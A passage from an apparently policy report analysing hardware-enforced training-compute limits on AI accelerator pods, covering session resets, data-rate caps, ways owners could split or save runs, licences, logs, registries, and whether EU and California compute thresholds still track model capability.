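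- **The reset erases all the memory inside the limit.** If the pod includes a host computer with a disk, the chips must erase the disk too. It would be easier to leave the host outside and limit the data that passes between it and the chips.
- **The owner cannot stretch the session.** A slowed clock would make 90 days last longer.

A designer could avoid the last problem by measuring the session in clock cycles of the arithmetic units. If a chip can perform at most k operations per cycle and the session lasts N cycles, the pod's limit is n × k × N. Slowing the clock would then slow the work by the same amount. (The meter and the arithmetic would have to use the same clock.)

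With a reliable operation counter, the chips could instead end the session once any of them had performed about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, its share of the 2 × 10^23. This would disrupt owners less, because a pod that was idle for most of the 90 days would not have to reset.

#### Changing the pod and the session

The next table gives the most operations that a pod could perform in one session, at the same 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. The number in brackets is roughly how many sessions it would take to reach 10^26:

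| Chips in the pod | 7-day session | 30-day session | 90-day session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 × 10^21 (52,000) | 8.3 × 10^21 (12,000) | 2.5 × 10^22 (4,000) |
| 64 | 1.5 × 10^22 (6,500) | 6.6 × 10^22 (1,500) | 2.0 × 10^23 (500) |
| 128 | 3.1 × 10^22 (3,200) | 1.3 × 10^23 (750) | 4.0 × 10^23 (250) |
| 1,024 | 2.5 × 10^23 (400) | 1.1 × 10^24 (94) | 3.2 × 10^24 (31) |
| 9,216 | 2.2 × 10^24 (45) | 9.6 × 10^24 (10) | 2.9 × 10^25 (3.5) |

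The last row has as many chips as a full Google Ironwood pod, although Google's chips are more than twice as fast as the table assumes. At the table's assumed speed, a pod of that size stays just below the European threshold in a 30-day session but passes it by itself in a 90-day session.

As with any per-pod limit, an owner can make up for smaller pods or shorter sessions by using more of them. The rule only divides the work into pieces, so its value depends on how hard those pieces are to combine.

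### What the rule lets through

The bound covers the work a pod does in one session, but an operator can move a model from one pod to another, or save it before a reset and reload it afterwards. The chips then treat the product of all the earlier work as ordinary input, which is the laundering problem described in the section on distributed runs.

The limit on outgoing data determines how easily this can happen. At the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart propose for a pod, about 970 gigabytes can leave in a 90-day session, enough for a model with more than 480 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Sending out a model that large would take the whole session, but one with 70 billion parameters would take 13 days, so the owner could train it for 77 days and still save it.

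A shorter session makes saving a model harder. Only about 76 gigabytes can leave in seven days, which is too little for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Compressing the model to 4 bits would probably reduce its quality somewhat, but it would then take up 35 gigabytes and could leave in a little over three days.

Saving and resuming a model is a minor weakness if the owner uses one pod at a time, because 500 sessions in a row would take more than a century. Using pods in parallel is a greater danger, because an owner could train 500 copies or parts of a model at the same time and combine them on an ordinary computer, or run ten sessions on each of 50 pods and finish in about two and a half years.

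The combined model would be worse than one trained in a single cluster, but nobody knows by how much. According to Epoch AI's rough trend for low-communication training, dividing a run among 500 groups would multiply the compute needed by about 3.4, so 10^26 operations divided this way would achieve about as much as 3 × 10^25 in a single cluster. That trend is based on groups that exchanged updates far more often than once every 90 days. Exchanging them so rarely would probably reduce efficiency much more, unless the owner trained separate experts that hardly needed to communicate.

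A designer could prevent models from leaving by limiting the total amount of outgoing data in a session instead of its speed. But if the total were too small for a model, even an honest developer would lose any model it trained in the pod at the next reset. The outgoing text could also take a great deal of computation to produce. At four bytes per token, 970 gigabytes is about 240 billion tokens, which could be used to train another model. The EU guidelines would count the compute used to generate that text if the developer kept it private, but the next pod would have no record of that compute.

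### What the rule blocks

The rule would also prevent a lot of lawful training. The Marin model described earlier needs about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both legal thresholds but nearly 14 times the limit for the 64-chip pod. Training even some small models would exceed the limit. The European Commission gives an example of a language model with only 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. It estimates the training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times what the pod could perform in a session.

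The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and the pod's limit is only twice that. California's threshold is 500 times the pod's limit. The state places no special duties on developers for training runs between the two, but one pod could not complete any of those runs in a session.

#### Strict and loose at once

A higher limit for each pod would block less lawful work but let an owner with many pods do more. Call the limit for one session L and the legal threshold H, and suppose an owner can combine the results of m sessions. For a run that has to stay in one pod, the rule is too strict by a factor of H / L. For a run that the owner can divide, it is too loose by a factor of m × L / H. Multiplied together, these give

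(H / L) × (m × L / H) = m

The product of the two errors doesn't depend on L, so changing the limit only exchanges one error for the other. An owner with 100,000 chips has about 1,560 pods of 64. If each pod runs one session and the threshold is 10^26, the rule is about 500 times too strict for undivided runs and three times too loose for divided ones. Raising L tenfold would make it 50 times too strict and 31 times too loose.

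The errors disappear only if m is one, meaning a single pod contains all the owner's chips and its results never enter another session. The maker would need to know how many chips the owner will eventually have, including those bought from competitors.

#### Running finished models

The rule is meant to leave ordinary use of AI alone, so the limit on incoming data has to be much looser than 1 megabit. If the 1-megabit limit also applied to incoming data, the pod would erase Llama 3.1 only 15 days after it finished loading. At 1 gigabyte per second, the model would load in under 14 minutes, and an owner with several pods could reset them at different times to keep a service running. However, the looser limit would also let a model from another pod load just as quickly.

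The pod also needs enough memory. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, slightly too little for DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits. Sixty-four chips hold about 5,100 gigabytes, which is more than enough for that model but too little for one with several trillion parameters at 16 bits. Serving a model also takes memory for each conversation, so the largest model a pod can serve is smaller than the weights alone would suggest.

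Scientific users would have a harder time. A climate simulation might need thousands of connected chips and produce 10 terabytes of results. Even if the simulation fitted in the pod, sending the results out at 1 megabit per second would take two and a half years.

A purely local rule like this could therefore suit chips sold for running models that fit comfortably in one pod, but applying it to every data-centre chip would harm lawful work more than its protection justifies.

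### Baseline rules in flexHEG

The flexHEG designs use a similar limit for a different purpose, as part of the baseline rules that apply once a chip's current rules or licence expire. Petrie and colleagues would let an isolated cluster keep working if it was small enough to be harmless, or so small that a malicious user could easily get the same computing power from unprotected chips. They argue that restricting work below that scale is largely futile.

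Under this baseline, an owner may always carry out runs up to the pod's limit, and larger ones as long as the chips have current rules or a licence. In the purely local version, no one can ever exceed that limit, so any error in choosing it affects lawful users permanently.

Petrie and colleagues do not describe a session limit, and a small pod may not need one. Running without a break for four years, the 64 chips in the example would perform about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, so regular resets are probably not worth the inconvenience. A session limit would keep a pod of 9,216 chips below the threshold, which it would otherwise pass within months.

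#### Signed exceptions

The baseline could also include exceptions for particular jobs. Authorities would sign workloads they considered safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Chips could then run those workloads even in a cluster larger than the basic rule allows. If authorities signed most popular models, the chips that serve them might never need a licence, and only owners who wanted to develop new models would have to apply for one.

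Exempting approved workloads would solve much of the problem of serving very large models. A chip can apply this exemption locally to workloads that the authorities approve before manufacture, but approvals for later models have to reach it from outside. Petrie and colleagues warn that an irrevocable approval is risky, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release. A state that could sign exceptions for itself could also undermine an international agreement.

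### Adding one outside input

Three kinds of outside information would each correct a different fault in the local rule:

| Added input | What it makes possible | What still gets through | What the owner has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from other chips | Pods can train together until their combined count reaches the threshold | Parts trained separately, and work hidden in ordinary data | An interlock on every chip |
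| A licence | A developer that has met its duties can exceed the local limit | Unlicensed runs divided into small enough pieces | Questions about the run, and the power of the licensor to refuse |
| A registry | A regulator knows how many pods each owner has | Runs that several owners share, and unregistered chips | Disclosure of how many chips it owns |

#### Logs

Operation logs that accompany data, described in the section on distributed runs, correct the largest error. The chips would check the operation count for the whole run instead of applying a fixed limit to each pod, so Marin could finish its training without interruption.

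The logged total would still differ from the legal one. If the chips recomputed intermediate results or evaluated the model between training steps, the log would include that work, and the chips would stop somewhat early. A chip maker could compensate by setting the limit a little higher, but the right margin would vary from run to run.

Logs also protect privacy better than the other two inputs, because the counts can stay inside the cluster. But they depend on interlocks that nobody has yet built into an accelerator, and they do not help a developer that is legally allowed to exceed the threshold.

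#### A licence

Petrie and colleagues suggest that very large training runs could require a licence, which an authority would grant after the developer passed an audit. The chips would enforce the local limit by default, and the licence would raise it for a particular run. The authority could make the licence conditional on the notification, risk assessment and published framework that the law requires.

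The licence's design also determines who has power over the run. Chips could accept a licence from any one of several governments, which makes a refusal by one of them less of a threat. They could instead require signatures from most of those governments, which makes it harder for one government to favour its own companies.

A licence gives large developers a lawful way to train in one cluster, so they have less reason to divide a run among smaller pods. Anyone can still divide an unlicensed run, since each pod below the limit needs no permission.

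Petrie and colleagues also describe a version without a licensor, which they call a binding commitment. Owners would lock their own chips into a rule for a fixed period and could not cancel it early. Two rivals could each commit to stay below 10^26 operations. Making one side's commitment conditional on the other's is difficult, so they suggest that the rivals take turns, committing some of their chips each time.

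#### A registry

A registry records how many pods each owner has, which the chips cannot determine themselves. With 64-chip pods and 90-day sessions, a regulator could concentrate on owners with hundreds of pods, because an owner with 50 would need about two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, even if it combined the pods' results perfectly.

Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, partly to stop anyone from stockpiling accelerators that lack a guarantee processor. They accept that malicious users could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

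The registry requires no new hardware, so it could be ready long before the other two inputs. But it shows only how much an owner could compute, and an owner with 500 pods may be using all of them to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

A licence would bring the local rule closest to the law, although logs would match the numerical threshold most accurately. A regulator that could add only one input should probably choose the licence, because it addresses the rule's worst fault, that of stopping developers that have done everything asked of them. Adding a registry as well would help the regulator find owners with enough unlicensed pods to matter.

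### Does the threshold still track capability?

All of this assumes that 10^25 or 10^26 operations is the right threshold, but training compute is an indirect measure of risk. Scher and Thiergart use it in their proposals because it is easier to define than safety, and say that an ideal agreement might instead depend on international approval of a developer's argument that its model is safe. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* adds that compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs and that the field needs standard methods.

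In Europe, the main complaint is that the threshold is too low. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The law lets the Commission change the figure to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

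Evidence from one leading developer suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations may be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

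If those totals include everything that California counts, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under its law. Anthropic would still have duties for any model above California's threshold, but the law would not require a transparency report for models below it. Those models could still be well above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, since California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times higher.

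A training-compute threshold can both include many unremarkable models that used a lot of compute and miss a few outstanding ones that used less. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one error and increases the other.

#### How thresholds could change

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. If a new model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. They do not want the tests to replace the threshold, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

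From January 2027, California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A trustworthy operation count from the chip would help them do so, even if the chip never stopped a computation.

A limit built into the chip is much harder to update. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that pace, a result that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After about three and a half years, it would take 2 × 10^23, few enough for one 64-chip pod to complete in a single session.

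This is a rough extrapolation, because improvements found in large runs may not all carry over to small ones. But three and a half years is within the time an accelerator remains useful at the frontier after its successor appears, so the 500-fold margin that makes the local rule so strict at first could be gone while many of the original chips were still in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres would still work as the compute needed for a violation fell, but would cost more because more owners would have enough compute. A built-in limit can't be adjusted in this way, and a maker who set it lower to make it last longer would block more lawful work from the start.
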